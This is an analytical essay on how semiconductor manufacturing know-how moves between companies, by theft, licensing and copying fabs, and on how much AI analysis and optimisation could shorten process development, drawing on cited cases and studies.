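In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager over 21 documents that he allegedly intended to use in China. AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets* reports that he is accused of plotting with a Hong Kong national in 2023 and 2024 to set up a Chinese company for analysing semiconductor materials. Prosecutors want a seven-year prison sentence for him. They said they could not prosecute the alleged partner because he had died, and that TSMC had detected the copying and recovered every document.

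The documents may have served mainly to impress investors. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China*, prosecutors think the manager copied them to prove his expertise to Chinese financial backers and technical experts. He took them home to study and intended to recruit Taiwanese engineers for the new company. According to 聯合新聞網's *國安首例…中共滲透 吸收台積副理竊密*, he told investigators he had not handed the documents over. The article also cites an industry view that the company was meant for reverse engineering.

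Similarly, in CXMT's case, Jeon testified that the Chinese government would not invest unless the company could achieve 18 nm. In both cases, someone who wanted money for a fab had to show that he could make advanced chips, and a rival's documents could help him do so long before he had the machines to make them. An AI system working for a newcomer would have less need of stolen documents to attract investment if it could demonstrate its skill on wafers in an existing fab.

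This case can't show how often theft fails, because courts see only the thefts that companies notice, and TSMC noticed this one before anyone had used the documents in a fab. Intruders have also taken confidential files from chip companies' computer networks, but no public evidence shows that such files alone have enabled anyone to run a leading-edge process. A successful thief would have good reason to hide the use of stolen files, and taking apart the finished chips could seldom prove it.

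### What an AI could do with the same material

None of these cases involved an AI system that could do a process engineer's work. CXMT's staff had to rely on their memories, 12 pages of notes and whatever each specialist could work out. A capable AI could use the same material more thoroughly, although nobody has publicly tested how much this would help.

An AI system would not have the problem that Samsung's former engineers had in August 2016. If each of 600 steps has ten settings, the process has 6,000 values, far more than a few people can remember. An AI system could store them all and copy them to as many fabs as its operator wished. This creates a new risk for a chipmaker that lets an AI run its process. When an engineer leaves, most of the recipe stays in the company's files, but someone who copied the AI and its working records could take both the recipe and much of the judgement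 needed to use it.

An AI could also look for mistakes in the notes. If whoever copied those 6,000 values got one in 200 wrong, the recipe would contain about 30 errors, and a single one might ruin the chip. Specialists can catch a strange temperature in their own step, but may miss one that looks reasonable there and causes trouble 300 steps later. An AI could simulate the steps in order, compare the result with a purchased Samsung chip and flag the values that did not fit. Its simulations would miss some errors, since nobody can fully predict how the steps interact.

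Combining the recipe with a teardown is already the obvious approach. Tom's Hardware notes that a recipe does not necessarily reveal the transistor's dimensions, the capacitor's shape or the mask layout, but that experienced engineers can recover such details from a commercially available chip. Each source can also fill gaps in the other. For example, if the stolen notes give the temperature of a heating step, engineers can work out its duration by measuring how far the boron spread. CXMT's engineers could have done this for the steps they considered most important, and an AI could extend it to every step that leaves a trace.

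An AI with documents from two companies could compare them to work out some of the reasoning that a recipe leaves out. If Samsung and SK hynix both clean the wafer at the same point, the clean is probably necessary. If they use very different temperatures, the temperature may not matter much, or another step may compensate for it. These inferences would be guesses until someone tested them on wafers, because both companies might have kept an unnecessary step out of habit.

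Adapting a recipe to other machines would be harder, and more valuable to China. Samsung's recipe named particular machine models, and engineers have to adjust the settings even when they use the same models. A Chinese fab limited to domestic etching machines needs to know what each step did to the wafer so it can find settings that have the same effect on its own equipment. An AI with a good model of plasma physics might narrow the search considerably, but it would still need measurements from the new machine. No such calculation could let an older scanner print the pattern from an EUV step in a single exposure.

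The AI could not learn from the notes or a finished chip how far each setting can drift before the yield falls. Samsung learned that by running wafers, and CXMT had to learn it again on its own machines. Published accounts do not break down the seven years from September 2016 to 2023 into construction, analysis and waiting for wafers, so they cannot show how much time better analysis would have saved.

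## How long transfer takes when the owner cooperates

When a chipmaker hands over its own process, the recipient gets the recipes, the list of machines and access to the engineers who wrote them. Secrecy therefore cannot explain any remaining delay, which must come from tacit knowledge or from the ordinary work of building and equipping a fab. Four authorised transfers help to distinguish these two causes.

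### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced a fab in Phoenix in May 2020 and began building it in 2021. In July 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the machines. insideHPC's *TSMC in Arizona Announces Higher Yields than Fabs in Taiwan* (2024) also mentions conflicts between workers and managers. TSMC brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan and sent hundreds of American recruits to Tainan, many of them for a year or more. By mid-2024 about half of its roughly 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan.

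Once the machines were running, progress was quick. The fab began trial production of 4 nm chips in April 2024, according to 3DTested's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs*. In October, Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American division, told a webinar that yield in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs, according to a participant cited by Fortune (2024). A wafer takes about three months to process at this node, so the Phoenix engineers had time for only about two complete, consecutive learning cycles. They can't have rediscovered much in that time, so most of what they needed must have arrived with the documents and the people.

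The 4-point difference in yield does not mean that Phoenix makes chips better than Taiwan does. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, point out that TSMC had already run the process in Taiwan for more than two years, and that most of the early chips in Arizona were small, around 1 cm², while Taiwan was also making Nvidia processors of nearly 8 cm². Even a modest difference in size could produce a 4-point gap. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives 90% for a chip of 1 cm² and 86% for one of 1.5 cm². It is unclear from Cassidy's reported remark whether he allowed for chip size.

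Construction and installation took up most of the four years between the announcement and the first trial wafers. Permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, according to Patel and colleagues. Some of the construction delay came from a lack of know-how about building fabs, rather than about making chips. TSMC's Taiwanese contractors had a decade of practice in its way of building fabs that American contractors lacked, so TSMC brought three of its Taiwanese partners to Arizona. Much work also remains after a fab is built. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reported in October that TSMC had finished constructing its second Phoenix fab but would not start high-volume production there until the third quarter of 2027.

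The know-how took more than six months to transfer, because the American engineers did much of their learning in Tainan while the building in Phoenix was still under construction. If the building had been ready in 2021, TSMC might have had to wait for its staff.

TSMC's earlier American fab, WaferTech, went much worse than the one in Phoenix. TSMC founded it in Washington State in 1996 as a joint venture with three customers, and needed four years to get it running normally. Even then, its profit margin on identical products was 20–25% below that of the Taiwanese fabs. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later recalled problems with costs, people and culture. None of these is clearly a lack of process knowledge, but the contrast suggests that a company can get better at transferring what it knows.

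The Phoenix fab also still depends on others for things that TSMC controls itself in Taiwan. TSMC makes its own process gases there, but in Arizona it buys them from an outside supplier, Linde. An outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

John Naughton's column on the move to Arizona, which Developsense quotes, dates from October 2023, a year before the first yield figures. His view that documents alone do not transfer know-how very well fits TSMC's decision to move large numbers of people. But the yields suggest the knowledge can be moved overseas fairly fast if the people who have it go too. The supply of such people is limited. Patel and colleagues think a rumoured TSMC fab in the United Arab Emirates might have slowed the Arizona project, because both would have needed the same Taiwanese engineers.

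### Samsung's 14 nm process at GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries already had a fab running in Malta, New York, when it licensed Samsung's 14 nm process in April 2014, so construction cannot explain the delay there. The two companies agreed to match their materials, recipes and machines so that either could make chips from the same customer design. GlobalFoundries qualified the first version of the process in January 2015, nine months after the deal was announced and at about the time Samsung itself began volume production. In November 2015, 19 months after the announcement, it reported that it had successfully made chips for its main customer, AMD, on an improved version. AMD's first graphics processors from that line went on sale in June 2016.

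A fair estimate is therefore that the know-how took nine to 19 months to transfer. Nine months is probably too low, because a process can pass its reliability tests while its yield is still poor. Neither company published its yields or the number of engineers they exchanged.

GlobalFoundries was unusually well prepared to receive the process. It had worked on a 14 nm process of its own, and it and Samsung had spent years developing earlier processes in an alliance led by IBM. CXMT, which employed former Samsung engineers and allegedly had Samsung's written recipe, took about four years to get from its first production to 18 nm memory. CXMT lacked the owner's help, but it was also a much younger company and faced export controls near the end.

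### IBM's 2 nm technology in Hokkaido

Rapidus was founded in August 2022, when the most advanced logic chips that Japanese companies made in Japan were around 40 nm, many generations behind the leading edge. That December it agreed to develop IBM's 2 nm technology for production. It sent about 150 engineers to work with IBM's researchers in Albany, New York, and in September 2023 it began building a fab in Chitose, Hokkaido.

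Rapidus started its pilot line in Chitose in April 2025, and by July it had announced gate-all-around transistors with the electrical properties it expected. That was three months after the line started but 31 months after the agreement with IBM, and Rapidus's engineers spent much of that time learning in Albany. As in Arizona, training overlapped with construction.

Rapidus's working transistor shows that it acquired the device design and enough of the recipes, the two layers of knowledge that are easiest to write down, but producing wafers profitably takes much more. IBM could not pass on experience of making 2 nm chips in volume because it has never had any. It showed its first 2 nm test chip in 2021, six years after giving up its own chip factories. Rapidus will therefore have to learn about yield by running wafers. Volume production is planned to start in 2027. Since IBM is willing to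 teach Rapidus everything else, a long struggle with yield after that would be good evidence for the view that some know-how comes only with practice.

### Copying a fab without understanding it

In the 1980s and 1990s, Intel developed a method called Copy Exactly, which does not depend on its engineers knowing everything that matters. Intel develops a process in one fab, then reproduces that fab elsewhere, down to the machine models, suppliers, plumbing and training. Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer, explained in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy Exactly! Technology Transfer Method* (1998) that engineers copy everything that might affect the process unless that is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit.

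They then compare the two fabs, starting with inputs such as gas flows and temperatures, then the result of each step on a wafer, and finally the yield and reliability of whole chips. If the inputs match but a film is thicker in the new fab, something they have not copied must be causing the difference, and they look for it.

Before Intel adopted the method, engineers at each site adjusted the process as they thought best, and yields at a new fab could lag for a long time. McDonald reported that later fabs matched the original almost from the start. He worked for Intel, but the result is plausible because engineers who copy everything get the important details right without knowing which ones they are, as with the short lead in Collins's lasers.

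Copy Exactly therefore transfers tacit knowledge without putting it into words, but only if the company has free access to a working fab and can buy the same machines. A Chinese fab with domestic etching machines could not use the method, even with all the owner's documents. The method also discourages improvement, because engineers who find a better setting at one site have to get it approved and introduced at every site.

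The cases differ in what the owner knew and where the recipient started:

| Transfer | Had the owner made it in volume? | Recipient at the start | Time to first good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC to Phoenix, 4 nm | Yes, for over two years | New fab, about half the staff from Taiwan | About 6 months from trial production to yields like Taiwan's |
| Samsung to GlobalFoundries, 14 nm | Not yet | Working fab, experienced staff | 9 months from licence to qualification, 19 to success with AMD's chips |
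| IBM to Rapidus, 2 nm | Never | No fab | 3 months from pilot line to working transistors; yield unknown |
| Intel to its own new fabs | Usually only in the development fab | New fab, staff trained at the original | Yields matched almost from the start, according to McDonald |

These times are all far shorter than a decade, but they exclude most of the training. In each case, the recipients could also work alongside the people who had developed the process.

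### Terafab's borrowed process

Terafab, a venture of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, is now attempting a harder transfer, since neither company has ever manufactured chips. *Intel, TSMC и Micron отказали Маску в покупке заводов для производства ИИ-чипов* (2026) relays a report in the Korean outlet The Elec that Musk first tried to buy existing fabs from Intel, TSMC and Micron, and that all three refused. An existing fab would have come with a running process and people who knew it. If the report is right, even an exceptionally rich newcomer cannot count on buying that know-how.

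Terafab apparently intends to license a process for its processors rather than develop one. Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2026 that it would use Intel's 14A, the successor to 18A, and that 14A was "not yet totally complete", according to the transcript on SemiWiki. In October Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed that Intel was still involved. Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* reports that Terafab is generally understood to be licensing the process, but the companies have not published the terms. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* cites a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji that Terafab is also working with Intel to adopt a 2 nm process.

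The arrangement may not be binding. SpaceX told prospective investors in its share prospectus that "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* found only one line about Terafab in Intel's federal filings.

Memory accounts for about 70% of the wafers that Terafab hopes to make, but the venture has not disclosed where its memory process will come from. Tom's Hardware mentions possible help from an unnamed Taiwanese company and a Tesla advertisement for a job that includes developing DRAM nodes. Terafab might therefore license its processor technology and try to develop at least part of its memory technology itself.

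It is also unclear whether Intel will help to get the 14A process running. Its help may matter more than the licence, since every successful recipient above learned from the owner's engineers. Terafab has itself begun hiring people from Intel. Zafar (2026) reports in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* that Gary Jiang, who had run Intel fabs in Arizona, joined Terafab in June.

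Musk's plans for the machines could make the transfer harder. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* that Musk intends to start with standard equipment, modify it to process more wafers, and build custom machines wherever there is a bottleneck. This is nearly the opposite of Copy Exactly. Each modified machine would need new settings, and if the yield then fell, Terafab's engineers would not know whether the cause was the modification or something they had failed to copy.

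TSMC has also discussed working with Terafab, but its chief executive, C. C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to run any fab involved. Musk says his own companies will run the fabs. According to 박, people in the industry think chipmakers fear passing their know-how to a customer who might become a competitor, although Wei did not give that reason.

Terafab is aiming for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* quotes Musk as putting "big error bars" on these dates. GlobalFoundries already had a running fab and experienced staff, and still needed 19 months to make working chips for AMD. Terafab has no fab and little experience, and it is relying on a process that Intel has not finished. Its schedule allows about 30 months from Intel's announcement to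 volume production. Musk's AI company, xAI, is also part of the venture, so Terafab could become the first real example of a newcomer that combines a licence, a lot of money and its own advanced AI.

### An AI that the owner lets in

Trade secret law is no obstacle for an AI system working inside TSMC, because TSMC may show its own recipes, failed experiments and machine logs to any system it chooses. TSMC might still choose to restrict access for fear of leaks. The AI's remaining difficulty would be knowledge that TSMC has never recorded. Naughton wrote that readers would not find this kind of knowledge in ChatGPT. That is surely true of a public chatbot, but a chatbot with access to a fab's records might find some of it.

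Chipmakers already use AI on such records, though usually with much narrower systems than a capable AI. TSMC's software for judging the condition of etching chambers and mining its tool logs is one example. The others below show how the work varies:

- **Sensor readings.** Fabs can measure the film on only a small share of their wafers. Gauss Labs, an AI company set up by SK hynix, trains software to predict the measurement for the others from the deposition machine's sensors. The companies said in 2023 that it had reduced variation in the process by 21.5%.
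- **Defect images.** In February 2025 Applied Materials introduced an electron microscope, SEMVision H20, that uses AI to separate real defects from false alarms. The company claims it analyses defects up to three times as fast as earlier machines.
- **Maintenance.** SK hynix introduced an in-house generative AI platform, GaiA, in 2025, and one of its intended uses is helping engineers to maintain equipment. Lam Research sells a robot, Dextro, that does some of the delicate manual work, such as tightening the bolts of a vacuum chamber to an exact specification.
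- **Simulation.** Samsung and Nvidia announced in October 2025 that they would build an "AI factory" with more than 50,000 of Nvidia's processors to connect data from design, equipment and quality control. They reported a twentyfold speed-up in calculating mask patterns.

These figures all come from companies with something to sell or a reputation to protect. The largest, Samsung's, is for faster calculation and has little to do with tacit knowledge. Gauss Labs' result is the most relevant, because its software learns relationships between sensor readings and films without anyone having to write those relationships down. No chipmaker has published a test of whether an AI can match its best engineers at deciding what to do about a strange reading.

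### How records can hold unspoken judgement

Suppose an experienced engineer sometimes stops a batch of wafers because the plasma "looks wrong", but can't explain what that means. The fab's computers store the pressure, power and light from the plasma for every batch, along with the engineer's decision. A model trained on thousands of these records can learn which patterns came before a stop, which might include a slight flicker in the light during the first two seconds. The model can then reproduce the engineer's judgement, even though nobody has put the rule into words.

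A model can't learn to reproduce an engineer's decisions if its data lacks the cue the engineer used. Suppose the engineer stops a batch when a pump makes an odd noise, and the fab has no microphone there. Out of 100 batches with identical sensor readings, the engineer stops the ten in which the pump was noisy. The model can learn that such batches have a 10% chance of being stopped, but it can't tell which ten. More data from the same sensors won't help, but a cheap microphone would.

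A model that imitates engineers can also copy their mistakes. If the engineers always scrap wafers after a certain flicker, the model will too, even if the flicker is harmless. Fabs can partly avoid this by also training the model on finished chips' test results, so that it could disagree with the engineers where the results show they were wrong. But wafers that were always scrapped have no such results, so the model couldn't learn from them whether the flicker was harmless.

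The same problem affects a company that has copied its fabs exactly. If a pipe is the same length in every fab, the records contain no evidence about whether its length matters. Engineers would have to try a different length to find out. An AI could inherit a working process without being able to tell which parts are necessary.

### What customer support suggests

The best field evidence that AI can pass on the practice of skilled workers comes from customer support, a much simpler job than chip manufacturing. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered questions by text chat for a large software company. The company gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they were free to ignore. The assistant used an early OpenAI language model, further trained on the company's own chats to favour the way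 the best agents wrote. Agents received it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not yet.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

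Two further findings suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' habits. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones after they received it. They also kept part of their improvement when the system broke down, so they had apparently learned something. The best agents had probably never written a manual of these habits, but their chats contained examples of them.

Support chats are close to ideal for this method because the text contains almost everything the agent knows about the customer and everything the agent does. In a fab, much of the evidence is physical, and some is never recorded. A support agent usually learns within the hour whether an answer worked, while an engineer may wait months for a finished chip. One customer's problem also rarely affects the next, but a change to an early manufacturing step can spoil hundreds of later ones. The study's AI was very weak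 by today's standards, so there is reason to expect more from a capable one, but a stronger model would not supply the missing data.

The assistant also helped the best agents least, because it had been trained on people like them. For TSMC, such a tool is therefore more promising for starting up a new overseas fab than for developing its next node. A system trained on the logs of its Taiwanese fabs could advise new engineers in Phoenix on faults that engineers in Tainan have already seen, and TSMC might need to send fewer people from Taiwan. Samsung or Intel could use the same method, but only to spread what their own best engineers know.

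## How many experiments rediscovery needs and what AI could save

An AI trained on a fab's records can spread what the fab's engineers already know. A company that wants to match TSMC without TSMC's records has to produce its own by running wafers. The time this takes depends on how many rounds of experiments the engineers need and how long each round lasts. A capable AI could shorten the thinking between rounds, and it might also choose experiments well enough to need fewer.

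### Counting learning cycles

If engineers have to see the results of one learning cycle before they can plan the next, development takes roughly

T = N × (w + a)

where N is the number of successive cycles, w is the time a wafer spends in the fab, and a is the time needed to measure it, find the fault and plan the next run. Suppose N is 12, w is 90 days and a is 30 days. Development then takes 1,440 days, or about four years. An AI that did all the analysis instantly would cut this to 1,080 days, because the wafers would still need 90 days each time. If it also halved the number of cycles, the total would fall to 540 days.

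Those values are invented, but there are some real ones. Shang-Yi Chiang, a former head of research and development at TSMC, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that developing a node took about six learning cycles, plus some shorter runs. He had explained this to board members of Sematech, an American research consortium, who wanted to know how TSMC could develop a node in a year or a year and a half when their own companies needed two years. Spread over six cycles, those times come to two to three months per cycle for TSMC and four for the others.

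Chiang answered that TSMC's research engineers worked three shifts, so their wafers kept moving all night. He told his rivals that "even if you are twice smarter than me, I still beat you up". He admits that "three times faster" was an exaggeration, because night shifts are less effective. But the formula supports his point, since a company that needs three cycles of 180 days takes 540 days, while one that needs six cycles of 60 days takes 360. An AI could do the night shift's analysis, but without robots, somebody would still have to come in to repair the machines.

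Wafer processing times have grown since then. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before fabs used EUV in production, put them at roughly 40 days for the 28 nm node and 80 to 85 days for 7 nm. For 2 nm, van Gerven gives 120 days, and Kazunari Ishimaru of Rapidus says a leading-edge wafer takes nearly six months. The last two figures appear to come from Rapidus, which advertises its own speed, so it has a reason to make other fabs look slow.

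Analysis can be much quicker. Hutcheson says in *Faster learning cycles* that chipmakers used to get an answer from their own laboratories in half a day to a day, but some later centralised or outsourced this work to save money and then waited one to two weeks. A company that loses 13 days per cycle is a quarter of a year behind after seven cycles. He blames this delay for several companies' failure to keep up after the 130 nm node, but offers no data. An AI could not eliminate all of the delay, because a person or machine still has to cut a slice from the wafer and put it under a microscope.

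The table below combines Chiang's six cycles with these newer figures. The last two rows use the 15 days that Rapidus promises for urgent lots.

| Case | Cycles (N) | Wafer time (w) | Analysis (a) | Total (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 12 | 90 days | 30 days | 1,440 days |
| 2 nm, slow laboratory | 6 | 120 days | 14 days | 804 days |
| 2 nm, instant analysis | 6 | 120 days | 0 | 720 days |
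| Urgent lots, slow laboratory | 6 | 15 days | 14 days | 174 days |
| Urgent lots, instant analysis | 6 | 15 days | 0 | 90 days |

Instant analysis cuts the total time by only about 10% when a wafer takes 120 days to get through the fab, but by almost half when it takes 15 days. Faster analysis is therefore much more useful to a company that has already made its fab fast.

A newcomer would probably need more than six cycles, since TSMC's engineers began each node with a working process from the previous one. The 1,440 days in the invented example happen to match the four years CXMT took to go from its first production to 18 nm memory, but nobody has published how many cycles CXMT ran.

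### Moving wafers faster

Shorter queues for the machines would speed up every cycle. The average time a lot spends in the fab equals the number of lots in progress divided by the number started per month, so if a fab has 12,000 lots in progress and starts 4,000 a month, each lot takes three months on average. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilisation could process wafers with practically no queues. A commercial fab can't afford to leave expensive machines idle, but a state that wanted to learn quickly might accept the cost.

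Rapidus's one-at-a-time wafer processing also helps engineers learn from each run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, they can correct a setting without waiting for a whole batch, and they collect more data from each wafer. Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reports that Rapidus started its first lot on 16 June 2025 and had working 2 nm transistors on 10 July. The article calls this 12 days, but its own dates are 24 days apart. Even 24 days is fast, although Rapidus presumably did not have to finish the chips to measure the transistors, because the fab adds most of the wiring later.

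The formula also assumes that each cycle tests one idea, but engineers normally split a lot of 25 wafers and give each group different settings. Suppose a setting has 1,000 possible values and a test wafer shows whether its value was too high or too low. Testing one wafer per round can halve the remaining range each time, while testing nine at evenly spaced values cuts it to a tenth.

| Wafers per round | Rounds needed |
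|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 31 | 2 |
| 999 | 1 |

The first few extra wafers save a lot of time, but saving more time after that takes many more wafers. The problem is worse when settings affect one another. Testing every combination of nine values for each of five such settings would take 59,049 wafers, so engineers have to choose which combinations to skip. A good model of the process could help them choose.

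A company could also start a new lot every week instead of waiting for the previous one to finish. But if each lot takes 120 days to process, the company would have started about 17 more before it saw the first result, and all of them might contain the same mistake.

The "short loops" that Chiang mentions save more time. Engineers run a wafer through only the steps they are working on, then measure it. If six of the 12 cycles in the invented example were partial runs of ten days each, the total would fall from 1,440 to 960 days. Instant analysis would then save 360 of those 960 days, or 38%, compared with 25% without short loops. But a partial run cannot reveal problems that appear hundreds of steps later, so engineers still need some complete runs to get the whole process working.

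### An etching contest

The best evidence on how many experiments AI could save comes from the contest at Lam Research, in which Kanarik and colleagues had people and algorithms search for an etching recipe in a simulated process. Each recipe had 11 settings, and the hole it etched had to meet six targets, including depth, width at the top and how far the walls bulged. Players paid $1,000 per recipe tested for the wafer and measurements, plus $1,000 per batch of recipes for the use of the machine.

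The team first tried 35,000 random recipes and estimated that 0.003% of possible recipes would meet the targets. This estimate is very rough because it corresponds to only about one success. But if there are ten trillion possible recipes, even 0.003% would be 300 million. This supports the view that a rival doesn't have to find TSMC's own settings.

Six process engineers and three people with no relevant experience took part. The engineers typically tested four recipes at a time, and in 95% of their choices they changed only one or two settings, based on what they expected the plasma to do. They made rapid progress at first, then struggled to meet all six targets at once. The best of them, a senior engineer, spent $105,000, which would cover about 21 batches of four recipes, or 84 recipes in total.

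The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts how well each untested recipe will do and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then picks the next recipe by weighing its predicted result against the chance of learning something from it. The team ran three versions 100 times each. Every run began with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching.

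| Who chose the recipes | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | 13 of 300 runs cost less than the engineer |
| Engineer, then algorithm after an early handover | 20% to 43% of runs cost less than the engineer, depending on the algorithm |
| Engineer, then best algorithm after a handover at the best time | Median cost of $52,000 |

Of the 13 successful runs by algorithms alone, 11 came from the same version. The team stopped most of the other runs when their cost reached $105,000, but let one continue until it met the targets, at a cost of $739,000.

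The combination worked because the engineer was better at finding a promising region and the algorithm was better at the final adjustments. At the handover, the algorithm received the engineer's results and a narrower range for each setting. The narrower ranges alone made a random recipe about 90 times more likely to succeed, raising the chance from 0.003% to 0.27%. Handing over too late raised the cost again, because the engineer's late experiments cost as much as any others but helped the algorithm very little.

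An algorithm can halve the cost without halving the number of rounds. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000 a batch, while an engineer's batch of four recipes cost $5,000. So $50,000 buys ten rounds of an engineer's experiments or 25 rounds of an algorithm's. The extra rounds matter little for a single etch, which a laboratory can repeat quickly, but they would be a serious drawback in experiments that tie up a wafer for four months.

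The contest was in some ways unfair to the algorithms. The engineers could look at a picture of each hole, but the algorithms received only the six measurements. The engineers also knew a lot of physics and chemistry. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with some of this knowledge could take over from the engineers earlier, and language models now make roughly that possible.

In other ways the contest was too easy. It covered a single step, and the mask opening was 200 nm wide, much larger than the finest features on a modern chip. The team avoided real wafers because variations between wafers, machines and measurements would have made the results hard to interpret, but process engineers must handle those variations. The simulator matched real etching data only qualitatively. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the abstract of a later talk about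 the contest, calls the virtual environment "not precisely predictive" but still useful for comparing people and algorithms.

### Language models and real machines

A language model has already been trained on text about plasmas and lithography, so it does not have to begin with 32 random guesses. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model could improve recipes for optical proximity correction. Light spreads as it passes the tiny shapes on a mask and distorts the printed pattern, so engineers change the mask to compensate. The recipes combine general settings with local rules for particular shapes and can run to thousands of lines, and a rule that fixes one spot can spoil another.

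The language model read process manuals, examined the places with the largest errors and proposed a change. A commercial simulator then predicted the printed pattern. After each trial, the model recorded lessons, including cases where an earlier lesson no longer applied, and consulted these notes before the next trial. It had ten trials for each of 20 small pieces of chip layout. The table shows the worst error in the position of a printed edge, averaged over ten pieces for each layer.

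| Method | Transistor-gate layer | First metal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Language model without the added guidance and notes | 17.3 nm | 19.6 nm |
| Full system | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

The comparison with Bayesian optimisation favours the language model, because the optimiser could only adjust general settings, while the language model could also write local rules. Comparing the two language-model rows is more informative. A version that could not revise its notes reached 8.1 nm on the gate layer, so most of the improvement there apparently came from the rest of the system, such as the manuals and layout-analysis tools. A capable AI may likewise depend heavily on good tools and documents.

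Li and colleagues used no wafers, and their layouts came from an academic design kit for a 45 nm process, which is several generations old. They ran each case only once. The gate-layer pattern also became about 1.6% more sensitive to changes in focus and exposure. This was within the team's limit but would slightly narrow the manufacturing window. But the main tests used a fairly small model that ran on four processors, so a stronger model might have done better.

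For etching, the closest successor to the Lam contest is *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025), which reports a recipe with a predicted hole depth of 2,256 nm, just inside a target range of 2,250 to 2,750 nm. The data came from random sampling designed to resemble real recipes, so the result is weaker evidence than the contest and shows little about what a plasma would do.

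AI systems have also begun to control real machines. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a language model writes recipes for a machine that coats mirrors by knocking atoms off a block of material, and the researchers check the mirrors by measuring how well they reflect X-rays. Independent measurements like this are important because a system that judges its own success can accept a bad recipe. The paper mentions an earlier system that judged its own results in a simulated deposition process and could settle on recipes that supplied too little gas to cover the surface fully.

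Other projects work on similar machines. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) examines how to connect a language model to a tool that grows films one atomic layer at a time. For *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), Leeftink, Doll and colleagues worked with staff of the equipment maker ASM Pacific Technology on the lasers that cut a finished wafer into chips.

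One of these experiments bears directly on tacit knowledge because it turned an algorithm's results into written advice that a person could use. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an automated system that grew films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, while an algorithm adjusted the temperature, the power and two gas flows. The researchers then extracted a growth rule from the results. A person who followed the resulting strategy, without any algorithm, nearly matched the system's best film after 58 runs. But 58 runs is a lot for four settings, and this was a single film, whereas a chip has hundreds.

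Some systems shorten analysis rather than reduce the number of experiments. *SemiFA* (2026) uses several AI agents working together to write reports on why chips failed. Based on the table of learning cycles, even a perfect version would save a leading-edge developer only days or weeks per cycle, unless its explanations also led to better experiments.

Each of these projects covers a single step, a single film or the analysis of a fault. They make it more plausible that AI could develop a step with far fewer experiments than the 2023 algorithms needed. They do not measure how many complete wafer runs are needed to make thousands of steps work together.

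### What simulation can replace

If engineers could predict the result of every recipe exactly, they would hardly need to run test wafers. Lam's simulator takes less than ten minutes per recipe on 16 processor cores. At a success rate of 0.003%, a random search would need about 33,000 recipes on average. Simulating them would take less than six hours on 1,000 computers with 16 cores each, while testing them on real wafers would cost at least $33 million. An AI developer has plenty of computers, so the main obstacle is the simulator's accuracy.

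Improving that accuracy takes data, which are scarce for anything new. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* calls this the "little data problem". Engineers have few clean measurements of each new stack of films, and a model trained on so few tends to memorise them instead of learning a general pattern. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a 2026 review, lists many attempts to combine AI with physical simulation. Some train a fast model on the output of a slow simulator. This saves computing time, but the fast model also learns the simulator's errors unless someone corrects it with real measurements.

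Small errors add up over a long process. Suppose a simulator predicts the position of an edge to within 0.5 nm at each step, and 100 steps affect that edge. If the errors are independent, the typical error at the end is 5 nm (0.5 × √100), the thickness of the transistor channel in the imec prototype. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total is 50 nm. Engineers can avoid much of this error by measuring wafers along the way and correcting the simulation, but that requires processing real wafers.

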